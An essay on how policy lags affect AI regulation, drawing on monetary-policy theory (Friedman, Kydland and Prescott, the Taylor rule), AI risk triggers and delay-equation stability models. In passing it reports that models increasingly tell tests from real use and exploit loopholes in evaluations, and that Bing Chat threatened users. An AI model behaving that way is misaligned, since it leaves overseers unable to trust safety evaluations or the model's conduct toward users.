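Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If that pace continued, agents could complete tasks about nine times as long by the end of the two years it might take to write and apply a law. Progress was faster than that, and by December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Legislators who write rules for current systems are in much the same position as a central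 bank that reacts to current inflation.

Early action may also work better, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, whose many interacting parts can produce sudden changes and failures that spread. It argues that in such systems the case for strong intervention may weaken over time even as the evidence improves. For example, closing borders can contain a pandemic at the start but does much less once the virus has spread. The paper warns that a fault in one widely used AI model could similarly spread through everything built on it.

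The same paper casts doubt on whether anyone can predict what AI systems will be able to do. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI "for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25 percent of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

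Acting early is in some tension with doubting forecasts. The pandemic comparison works because epidemiologists can estimate how fast a virus spreads and how it is transmitted, so they have some idea which measures might slow it. Kolt and colleagues respond to the tension by calling for rules that regulators can revise as they learn. Such rules make an early mistake less harmful, but regulators still need a way to choose the early measure.

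### Finding out before restricting

The most useful measures to start with are those that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

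They also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

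By 1965 doctors had much evidence that smoking caused cancer, so tobacco is mainly an example of ignoring observed harm. Climate change is a better example of acting on forecasts, because scientists predicted damage before they could detect it, and people looked for it because of those predictions. Both cases also come from a list of warnings that proved right, so they have the same selection bias as the stories about flags in front of cars.

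The argument for gathering evidence does not depend on that history. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

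Their 15 proposed goals are meant to produce information whatever the main risk turns out to be. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced systems, including unreleased models like those behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026. They would also assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and report on computing power, security, shutdown procedures and serious incidents. Other goals include labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers.

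Courts could also compare one developer's safety documents with another's. Casper and colleagues expect this to encourage better practice, because a company that keeps poor records would look careless beside its competitors. Without a duty to keep records, companies have an incentive to avoid documenting risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against describing dangers in documents that an opposing lawyer might later find.

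A rough calculation shows why these measures need less evidence than restrictions do:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ loss it would prevent if the forecast is right

Suppose forecasters predict a $10 billion loss. A reporting duty that costs $100 million and would let the government prevent the loss is worth having if the forecast has at least a 1 percent chance of being right. If a restriction would also prevent the loss but costs $5 billion, it is worth having only if that chance is at least 50 percent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two thresholds is the main reason to treat reporting duties and restrictions separately.

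The calculation favors reporting, since a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. Testing can also give false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Some process rules can also become restrictions. Requiring a developer to publish an independent assessment gathers information, but if the system must pass that assessment before release, a mistaken test can block a harmless product. Casper and colleagues reply to complaints about cost by noting that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. They answer the worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules later by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

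The two sides are closer on this narrower question than their arguments suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize, calls for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". It also supports registration, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that the article gives regulators no particular role in them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments should make these measures compulsory.

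Restrictions based on forecasts are easiest to defend when they are small and reversible, like the Fed's first quarter-point rise. Several AI companies took a similar step in 2025, adding safeguards to new models without waiting for an attack. According to Bengio and colleagues, they did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could loosen the safeguards if later tests showed less danger. A long ban on training advanced models would need much stronger evidence, because the lost research and products would be hard to recover if the forecast proved wrong.

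### What the forecasts have to get right

A forecast used to set policy has to be at least better than assuming that conditions will stay as they are until the policy takes effect. It does not have to name the year in which a disaster will happen. A credible chance of serious harm may be enough to justify a reporting duty.

Before imposing a costly restriction, an AI regulator needs to estimate both how a risk will develop without it and how much the restriction would reduce that risk. The central bank Svensson describes likewise has to predict inflation at its current interest rate and how far changing the rate would move that prediction. A regulator could correctly predict that a risk will grow and still choose a restriction that barely reduces it, for example because the work moves to another country.

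Forecasters also have to discover their mistakes in time for policymakers to change course. In 1994 the Fed could compare each month's inflation figures with its forecast. A prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe in five years cannot be checked this way unless the forecaster also says what people should be able to measure after one year and after two.

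## The case for rules and triggers fixed in advance

A regulator can avoid both waiting and forecasting by deciding in advance what it will do and under which conditions. Supporters of such rules object that waiting and forecasting both rely on officials to judge the situation correctly and then do what they said they would. Friedman challenged the first assumption in the 1950s. Kydland and Prescott challenged the second in 1977, with an argument that holds even if officials forecast perfectly.

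### When policy adds to the swings

Friedman distrusted both policy that reacts to events and policy that relies on forecasts. Cagan and Schwartz quote his complaint that we seldom know "which way the economic wind is blowing" until months later, let alone which way it will blow when a measure takes effect.

Friedman put the argument into mathematical form in the early 1950s, in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*. Suppose that disturbances such as bad harvests make national income swing around its average. Policy adds ups and downs of its own. The variance of income, which measures the size of the combined swings, is:

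variance of income = D² + P² + 2 × r × D × P

D is the standard deviation of the disturbance, P is the standard deviation of the policy's effect, and r is the correlation between them. The correlation is −1 if policy always pushes against the disturbance in exact proportion, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Without policy the variance would be D², so policy helps only if the other two terms add up to less than zero. That requires:

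r < −½ × P ÷ D

For a policy to reduce the overall swings, its correlation with the disturbance has to be below −0.25 if the policy's swings are half as large as the disturbance's, and below −0.5 if they are equally large. A policy unrelated to the disturbance always makes the overall swings bigger.

Policy can be right more often than not and still make income less stable. Suppose a disturbance moves income up or down by 1 percent each year with equal probability, and policy also moves it by 1 percent. Policy then reduces the variance of income only if it offsets the disturbance more than three times in four. A policy half as strong has to be right more than five times in eight. A government that was right 60 percent of the time would increase the variance in both cases.

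The condition holds whatever the true lag is, so doubts about Friedman's lag estimates don't affect it. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* calls this analysis his most important work on stabilization policy and suggests that he later played it down in favor of looser empirical arguments. But we can't tell from the condition alone whether real policies meet it. In *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?*, Gordon (1978) cites Stanley Fischer and Phillip Cooper's reply that long lags alone call for more active policy, and that only variable lags count against it.

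It also allows for small measures. With a correlation of −0.5, a full-strength policy leaves the variance unchanged, but a half-strength one cuts it by a quarter. Brainard reached a similar conclusion with a different argument.

The condition applies only partly to AI because it describes swings around an average, whereas a harm from AI could keep growing. A late restriction on such a harm may be too weak, but it would still act against it. Friedman's worry fits better when the problem changes form, so that a law written for one kind of AI system takes effect after developers have moved on to another.

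### Friedman's rule and why central banks dropped it

In 1948 Friedman wanted the government's budget to stabilize the economy. Tax rates and benefit rules would stay fixed. In a recession tax receipts would fall and benefit payments would rise, and the government would cover the gap by creating money. In a boom the reverse would happen. Nobody would have to recognize a recession first, and the decision lag would be very short. By contrast, even a change in tax rates planned in advance takes time, because officials still have to print forms and tell taxpayers.

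Friedman (1961), in *The Lag in Effect of Monetary Policy*, added two political reasons for automatic policy. Officials with discretion sometimes use it for other goals, such as holding down the interest on government bonds. They are also slow to reverse a mistake, so one wrong decision tends to follow another.

By 1960 he had come to fear that even automatic reactions to the business cycle might arrive at the wrong time, so he wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate, whatever the economy was doing. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) describes an extreme version that a clerk could carry out, in which the central bank adds to its holdings of government bonds every week at a rate of 4 percent a year.

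The rule depends on velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar. Roughly:

growth of spending = growth of money + growth of velocity

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, gives an example from 1992, when the Federal Reserve's target for money growth was 2.5 to 6.5 percent. If output grows by 2.5 percent a year and velocity is steady, that range implies inflation between 0 and 4 percent. But if money grows by 4 percent and velocity falls by 3 percent, spending grows by only about 1 percent. That isn't enough to buy the extra output at existing prices, so either prices must fall or output must grow more slowly.

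Many countries adopted money targets from the mid-1970s, but the velocity of money proved unstable over short periods during the 1980s. Fischer considers this the strongest argument against a constant money growth rule, since some changes in velocity are predictable and the rule requires the central bank to ignore them. Gordon adds that when the price of oil jumps, constant money growth leads to both more inflation and more unemployment. Central banks went back to using interest rates to guide policy.

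Friedman's case for rules also had a logical gap, as Fischer points out. If a rule works well, a committee with full discretion can follow it while keeping the option to change its mind. Until 1977 it was hard to say what a competent central bank would gain by giving up that option.

### Why good forecasts are not enough

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that discretion fails even when officials agree on their goals and know exactly when and how strongly their policies will work. It fails because people predict what the officials will do and act on that prediction first.

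Their simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, and a government that decides each case on its merits will protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both.

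Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a promise that is best to make today may be best to break when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott's main example of it is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, for instance because employers and workers have already agreed on wages:

unemployment = natural rate + k × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

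Here k measures how much a surprise matters. Suppose k is 1, the natural rate is 5 percent, and the central bank wants to minimize the sum of inflation squared and four times unemployment. The table gives that sum for each case, so lower is better.

| | Bank delivers 0 percent inflation | Bank delivers 2 percent inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People expect 0 percent | 20 | 16 |
| People expect 2 percent | 28 | 24 |

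The bank promises zero inflation. If people believe it, the bank does better by breaking its promise, because 2 percent inflation lowers unemployment to 3 percent and the total from 20 to 16. People know this, so they expect 2 percent. Keeping the promise would now push unemployment up to 7 percent, so the bank delivers the 2 percent that everyone expected. Unemployment is 5 percent, the same as it would have been with no inflation, but the total is 24, compared with 20 for a bank that could not break its promise.

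This bank can't bind its own later decisions. Better forecasts would not help, since it already knows everything, and it is neither short-sighted nor badly run. The result depends on the bank's goal, though. Fischer calls it crucial that the policymaker aims for more output than the economy normally produces. A bank content with the natural rate of unemployment would have no reason to create unexpected inflation.

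AI regulators could easily face the same problem as the government in the flood-plain example. A government might announce that it will withdraw any AI model found to be unsafe. By the time it finds a fault, hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, making it difficult to withdraw, as in the Collingridge dilemma. Developers who expect leniency then have a reason to win customers quickly. A condition that developers must meet before release would be the equivalent of a ban on building houses on the flood plain.

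Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker breaks one. They also suggested that Congress set the rules for monetary policy and taxation, and that any change take effect only after two years.

### A rule that still reacts

A rule does not have to prescribe the same action every year. The best-known one that responds to conditions is the Taylor rule for the Federal Reserve's interest rate:

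interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

Inflation is the rate over the past four quarters, and the output gap is how far output is from its trend. The first 2 is the inflation target, and the last 2 is Taylor's estimate of the normal real interest rate. When inflation and output are both on target, the formula gives 4 percent. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above trend, it gives 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2, or 7.5 percent. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by one and a half points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

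Nelson (2025), in *From Friedman to Taylor*, credits Taylor with connecting Friedman's tradition of rules to how central banks set interest rates. Taylor's formula needs no forecast of inflation, and it calls for much smaller rate changes than Svensson's procedure. With inflation on target and output 1 percent above capacity, it raises the rate by half a point, whereas the bank in the earlier example had to raise it by three points to get inflation back to target within two years.

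The formula closely matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Fed cut rates to calm the markets. Taylor did not want anyone to follow it mechanically. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the average monthly price of oil rose from $17 in July to $36 in October. Following the formula would have meant raising interest rates, because prices were set to rise by more than output fell. But the price of oil for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4 a barrel, so traders evidently expected the shortage to pass. Taylor thought the Fed should leave its rate where it would have been without the oil shock.

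That was a forecast and an act of discretion. The rule lets outsiders see the departure and ask why. Taylor proposed that Fed staff show the committee, at each meeting, how its recent decisions compared with the formula.

### Triggers for AI

AI policy has several triggers of this kind, and they differ in how close the measured quantity is to the harm.

The trigger furthest from observed harm is the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers know how much computing power they plan to use, so the trigger can apply before the model exists. Legislators went through the decision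 lag once, when they wrote the threshold into law, and nearly all of it is removed for each new model because nobody has to show that the model is dangerous.

If-then commitments depend on tests of a model's abilities, a measure closer to the harm. Holden Karnofsky described them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help from it, and would have to halt until that safeguard was ready.

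Many companies have built such commitments into their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, under which laboratories handling deadlier germs need stricter containment. A company with such a framework does not have to start arguing about safeguards when the test result arrives, and it can prepare them while the model is still below the threshold, which shortens the implementation lag. But most frameworks are voluntary, so a company can rewrite its own, and Kydland and Prescott would expect it to be tempted to do so when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

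Some proposals would put the levels into law. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which would give US technical, defense, intelligence and health agencies six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would come with required safeguards. The deadline would limit delay by the agencies, but Congress would first have to pass the law.

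Agencies often miss deadlines, and Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect automatically when they do. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned untreated waste from landfills by fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. Because the trigger is a date, it is very hard to dispute. A strict default also gives companies that would normally gain from delay a reason to help the agency finish on time. But legislators have to write the default before the experts have done their work, so it may be a poor rule if it takes effect.

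Triggers can also be based on harm itself. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies them to robots that run on general AI models. In its warehouse example, a review starts if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Possible responses include advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the employer, and a faster competition review if one supplier controls most of the automation. The paper presents the numbers as illustrations and does not test them.

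Liu's trigger is reactive, since workers have already lost hours when it goes off. It mainly shortens the recognition lag, because ordinary employment statistics record whether people have jobs but not changes in what they do all day. It shortens the decision lag less than it appears to, because Liu counts the opening of a formal review as a response, although officials are only beginning to decide at that point. An automatic payment to the affected workers, which he also proposes, would save more time.

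None of these triggers shortens the effect lag. Friedman thought little could be done about that lag in monetary policy, and a safeguard that takes a year to work won't work any faster if a company adopts it quickly. Legislatures may also refuse to commit themselves in advance. Gordon recalls that in the 1960s economists tried and failed to get the US president standby authority for quick, temporary tax changes.

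### When the measure stops working

A threshold fixed in law can become a poor measure of risk as technology changes. Training compute has become a poorer guide to a model's abilities now that developers also improve models after the initial training and let them use more computing power to answer. Two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in ability, so a dangerous one may fall below the threshold while a harmless one exceeds it.

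Money targets failed in a similar way, partly because people respond to rules. Fischer discusses a plan from the 1930s to make banks hold full reserves against their customers' deposits, which would have given the government firm control of the money supply. He argues that people would have invented other means of payment and lawmakers would have had to keep changing the rule to catch up. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. AI developers could likewise design training to stay just under a threshold, or choose the tests their models are least likely to fail.

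Measuring abilities directly avoids the problem with computing power, but the tests can be gamed. Bengio and colleagues found models exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a result can be wrong even when the developer is honest. To counter gaming, Liu proposes having outsiders verify the data and revising the thresholds periodically. Regulators could also sensibly use computing power, the cruder measure, only to decide which models to test. If a model crosses the computing threshold and then passes its tests, the developer has only done some unnecessary paperwork. The AI Act partly follows this approach. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

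Each of these corrections again leaves something for officials to decide. For example, Britain's Bank Act of 1844 limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In several crises the Bank exceeded the limit to keep lending, and Parliament usually passed an act afterwards to excuse it. Sticking to the limit might well have made the panics worse. But after this had happened twice, people had good reason to expect it again, and banks that expect a rescue can take more risk.

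Review dates have a milder version of the same drawback. Fischer suggested that any monetary rule should include a procedure for amending it, and an AI threshold needs one even more. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay looks badly suited to AI, because the systems could change greatly before a correction took effect. But their argument is mostly about the temptation to relax a rule once it becomes hard to keep. A law could therefore let a regulator tighten a threshold within weeks but make it wait much longer to loosen one. Developers would then know that last-minute pressure could not get them an exemption. They would also remain bound by any threshold tightened on a false alarm until the delay ended.

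## How long a lag makes reaction unstable

Letting a regulator tighten a threshold within weeks shortens the decision lag but not the other parts of the policy lag. The longest lag at which a reactive policy stays stable depends on how fast the harm grows, and a one-equation model is enough to find that limit.

### A model with one equation

Let h be the amount by which some harm exceeds the level a government will tolerate. Left alone, this excess grows at a rate a. If a is 0.058 per month, the excess grows by about 6 percent a month and doubles in a year. The government restricts AI in proportion to the excess, with a strength k. Because of the policy lag, which mathematicians write as τ (the Greek letter tau), today's restrictions respond to the harm of τ months ago:

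rate of change of h = a × h(now) − k × h(τ months ago)

Without a lag, harm falls whenever k is larger than a, because policy then removes more harm each month than growth adds. With a lag, policy responds to an older and smaller measure of harm.

When k equals a, the harm changes at a rate of a times its rise over the past τ months. If it has been rising by s a month, it has risen by s × τ during the lag, so it will next rise by aτ × s a month. The rise therefore slows and eventually stops if aτ is below 1, but keeps getting faster if aτ is above 1.

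Responding more strongly does not help once aτ reaches 1. Hayes proved in 1950 which combinations of growth, strength and lag bring the excess back to zero, and Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives another proof. If aτ is 1 or more, no value of k works. The critical lag is therefore:

critical lag = 1 ÷ a = doubling time ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × doubling time

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. An unchecked harm grows to about 2.7 times its initial size during a lag of this length.

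| Doubling time (months) | Growth rate a (per month) | Critical lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.173 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 0.099 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 0.058 | 17.3 |
| 24 | 0.029 | 34.6 |

A harm that doubles every six months has a critical lag of less than nine months, so a two-year policy lag is almost three times that limit. If the harm doubles every five years, a two-year lag is less than a third of the critical lag. All four parts of the policy lag count toward τ, so a government that decides in a week but needs a year to enforce its decision still has a lag of more than a year.

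When the lag is too long, reaction still slows the harm's growth but never brings the harm back under control, which is what "unstable" means here. In this model, the best reactive policy lowers the growth rate from a to a − 1/τ. With a two-year lag, a harm that would have doubled every six months doubles about every nine months instead.

### Too weak and too strong

When the lag is below the critical lag, the government can control the harm, but only if it responds with a suitable strength. The strength must be greater than a, or the harm outgrows the response. It must also stay below an upper limit, because policy keeps tightening for a while after the harm starts to fall, and then keeps loosening after the harm starts to rise again.

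At the upper limit, the excess swings up and down by the same amount forever. Putting such a swing into the model gives two conditions:

θ ÷ tan θ = aτ

upper limit on k = a ÷ cos θ

The angle θ is how far the swing advances during one lag, in radians, where a full swing is 2π. If aτ is 1 or more, the first condition has no solution of the required kind, because θ is smaller than tan θ between 0 and a quarter of a swing. As the lag approaches its critical length, the upper limit falls toward a and the range of workable strengths shrinks to zero.

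| aτ | Lag in doubling times | Strength k must lie between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | a and 5.7a |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | a and 2.5a |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | a and 1.4a |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | a and 1.2a |

The next table shows a harm that doubles every year under a policy with a lag of 8.7 months, so aτ is 0.5. The excess is 1 when the first restrictions take effect. A negative number means that the harm is below the tolerated level and the government has restricted AI more than it wanted to.

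| Months after restrictions start | Too weak (0.8a) | Within the limits (1.5a) | Too strong (3a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 1.6 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| 43 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 65 | 3.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 87 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

The weak policy still prevents most of the harm, since without it the excess would have grown to almost 150 by the last row. Over the period in the table, the strong policy keeps the excess smaller than the weak one does, but its swings keep growing, so the public alternates between too much harm and too much regulation.

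The swings in the last column also depend on the government loosening restrictions as readily as it tightens them. Real laws often stay in force after the problem they address has shrunk. A government that never loosened restrictions would avoid the swings but keep rules designed for a much larger harm.

### Harm that does not grow by itself

Some harms stay the same size until someone deals with them. A fixed number of employers may use a biased hiring system, for example. In the model, a is then zero:

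rate of change of h = −k × h(τ months ago)

The limits now depend only on the product kτ. According to *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky, 2026), the policy brings the excess back to zero if kτ is below π/2 (about 1.57). If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the excess can shrink without swinging past zero.

With a 12-month lag, a government can stay within the first limit by removing harm each month at a rate of up to 13 percent of the excess it measured a year earlier. To avoid any swing, it has to keep that rate at or below about 3 percent. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) notes that a response within the first limit remains stable if the harm also fades by itself.

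According to Berezansky and colleagues, when lags and strengths vary over time, the guaranteed limit falls from 1.57 to 1.5 for a single response and can fall to 1 for several responses with different lags. These reductions are fairly small, and in each case a sufficiently gentle response keeps the system stable however long the lag is, provided the lag has a maximum.

That remedy isn't available for a growing harm, because k has to exceed a. This is the main reason advice from settings where problems stay the same size can mislead an AI regulator. Acting slowly when information is poor is good advice for the hiring system, but it can let a fast-growing harm get out of control.

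Inflation can also accelerate if a central bank does nothing, because higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper at an unchanged interest rate, which encourages spending and raises inflation further. In the worked example of Svensson's procedure, if the bank never changed its rate, the gap between inflation and its target would eventually grow by about 31 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years. A rate change takes two years to affect inflation, so the lag is about 0.8 doubling times. The comparison is rough because the example has two linked equations, but it suggests that a central bank with a two-year lag can rely on reacting, while a regulator facing faster growth cannot.

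### Reacting to the trend

A government can also respond to how fast the harm is rising. Let m be the strength of this second response:

rate of change of h = a × h(now) − k × h(τ months ago) − m × (rate of change of h τ months ago)

In the earlier test, with k equal to a, a harm that has been rising by s a month will next rise by (aτ − m) × s a month. The rise slows if aτ is below 1 + m, so a larger m allows a longer lag.

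But m has to stay below 1. At 1 or above, each sudden change in the trend makes policy produce an equal or larger opposite change one lag later, which causes another in turn. Responding to the trend can therefore almost double the critical lag, to nearly 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times. For a harm that doubles every seven months, the critical lag rises from about 10 months to about 20.

Control engineers have found the same limit for a much wider class of rules. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) studied how long a delay a fixed linear rule can handle when the quantity it controls would otherwise grow without bound. A linear rule is one whose response doubles when the measured problem doubles. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) restates the result, which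 limits the delay to 2/a for a single growing quantity. No fixed linear rule can handle a longer delay, however much of the past it takes into account.

The limit applies to a rule that has to work for every lag from zero up to the longest one. *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant* reports that a fixed linear rule can stabilize a system at lags beyond this limit. Such a rule is not guaranteed to work at some shorter lags, so it is more useful to an engineer who knows the lag in a circuit than to a government that cannot say whether a law will take one year or three to work.

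Trends are also harder to measure than levels. When a government compares two incident counts, the difference includes the errors in both and any effect of a change in reporting between them. With m close to 1, policy would pass most of a false rise on to developers.

### Acting on a forecast

In this model, the critical lag does not change if the government projects the latest harm figure forward and restricts AI in proportion to that forecast. If harm doubles during the lag, the forecast is twice the latest figure, so the government is still reacting to the same old figure, only twice as strongly.

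A useful forecast also subtracts the effect of restrictions that the government has already adopted but that have not yet worked. Svensson's bank did this when it cut its rate while inflation was still above target. If the forecast is exact, policy responds to the harm that will exist when the measure takes effect:

rate of change of h = a × h(now) − k × h(now)

With an exact forecast, the lag drops out of the equation, so any k larger than a stabilizes the harm, however long the lag. The forecast can't prevent the harm from growing before the first measure takes effect, so a government that starts late will still face a larger problem.

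The difficulty returns if the forecast uses the wrong growth rate. Suppose the restrictions in force are just strong enough to hold harm steady above the tolerated level, and the restrictions on the way are equally strong. A forecaster who underestimates growth will expect those restrictions to reduce the harm. If the underestimate is large enough, they will forecast that harm will fall below the tolerated level, and the government will loosen its policy when it should tighten it.

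Let b be the growth rate the forecaster uses. Policy can control the harm only if:

(a − b) ÷ a < 1 ÷ forecast growth during the lag

Forecast growth is the factor by which the forecaster expects an unchecked harm to grow during the lag. If the forecaster expects the harm to double, policy can work as long as the estimated growth rate is less than 50 percent too low. The limit falls to 25 percent for fourfold growth and about 6 percent for sixteenfold growth. A government with a two-year lag that expects harm to double every 6 months is forecasting sixteenfold growth, and it would lose control if the true doubling time were 5.6 months.

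The condition already accounts for constant updating with new harm figures. Those figures correct the forecast's starting point, but the wrong growth rate distorts each new projection. A forecaster who also revises the growth rate can do better. Overestimates of the growth rate can be somewhat larger before they produce swings.

Forecasting is therefore most useful when the lag is moderately too long for reaction to work. When the lag is three or four doubling times, forecasting requires a precision that few forecasters in any field achieve, and shortening the lag may be easier than improving the estimate.

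### Whether long lags call for gentler policy

Economists began to analyze lags in this way in the 1950s. In a 1954 article, A. W. Phillips, an engineer turned economist, compared three kinds of stabilization policy. A policy that responded only to the current gap in output left part of the gap uncorrected. One that responded to the accumulated gap removed the remainder but tended to cause swings. Adding a response to how fast the gap was changing damped the swings. In 1957 Phillips tested policies on electronic analogue computers and found that stability depended on both the average lag and how a policy's effects were spread over time.

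Friedman drew a simpler lesson from lags, which was that central banks should leave the growth of money alone. Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, tested this advice with a model that treats long lags and variable lags separately:

output gap this period = β × output gap last period + effect of policy + random shock

Policy responds to the latest known gap and the latest change in it. Cooper and Fischer judged each policy by the long-run variance of output.

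They found that long but constant lags call for stronger policy. Suppose β is 0.5, so that half of each gap would remain in the next period without any action. The best response to the latest change is equal in size to that change if the average lag is one period, and four times the change if the average lag is four periods. The best response to the level of the gap is the same in both cases. With these responses, only each period's new shock disturbs output, and a longer lag does not make output less stable.

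Variable lags have the opposite effect. In another version, where the effect of policy builds up before it fades, the best response to the latest change is 14.4 times its size if the lags are constant. It falls to 2.75 times with the most variable lags reported for that version. Policy reduces the variance of output by about 17 percent with constant lags but by only 5 percent with variable ones. Cooper and Fischer explain that when lags vary, changes in output become an even less reliable guide to new shocks than the level of output does. Like Brainard, they recommend responding more gently when an instrument's effect is uncertain.

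Neither result supported Friedman's constant growth rule. Cooper and Fischer never found it to be the best policy, and a weak response always improved on it when β was positive.

They assume, however, that β lies between −1 and 1, so every gap eventually closes even if the central bank does nothing. A weak policy may miss a chance to reduce the gap, but it can't let the gap grow without limit. A growing harm would have a β above 1, and its variance would not be finite without a policy response.

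Policy in their model also has some immediate effect, which is why a stronger policy can make up for a slow build-up. In the model of growing harm, policy has no effect until the whole lag has passed, and a stronger policy mainly adds to the later overshoot. AI regulation probably falls between the two, because some developers change their behavior as soon as a law looks likely. The critical lag constrains policy less when more of the effect arrives early.

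Variable lags are a serious problem when harm is growing. Suppose harm doubles every year and a new rule might take either 6 or 14 months to work. With a 6-month lag, the strength k can be anywhere between a and 3.9a. With a 14-month lag, it has to be between a and about 1.4a. A government that does not know which lag to expect has to choose from the narrower range. If the lag might be 18 months, no strength is safe. Uncertainty about the lag therefore calls for a gentler response, but k must still be greater than a to stop the harm from growing.

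### Simulating a delayed regulator

In these models, harm grows or shrinks regardless of how anyone expects the regulator to act. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) simulates a regulator whose subjects respond to it. In each run, 240 agents repeatedly choose between loyal, moderate and radical behavior. Radical behavior brings the largest reward and the largest punishment. The regulator punishes more often when its alarm signal is high, but the signal is based on what the agents did several steps earlier.

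Itkin compared three kinds of agents. The first kind ignored the regulator. Reactive agents followed a simple rule based only on the latest alarm signal. Learning agents adjusted their choices according to past rewards and punishments. The table gives the share of runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway", out of 50 for each combination.

| Delay (steps) | Agents that ignore the regulator | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
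| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents became more radical whenever the delayed signal was low. Punishment arrived after they had radicalized, the signal rose, and the cycle repeated. Instability rose sharply between a delay of two steps, where 90 percent of runs were stable, and a delay of three, where 62 percent were in runaway. Learning agents remembered earlier punishments, so they were slower to exploit a quiet period.

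A run counts as "runaway" if more than 40 percent of agents are radical at any point in its second half. The average radical share in that period never exceeded 30 percent, so the share swung widely but did not keep growing. The runaway rate depends on the cutoff chosen. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, raising the cutoff from 30 to 50 percent lowers the rate from 100 to 64 percent.

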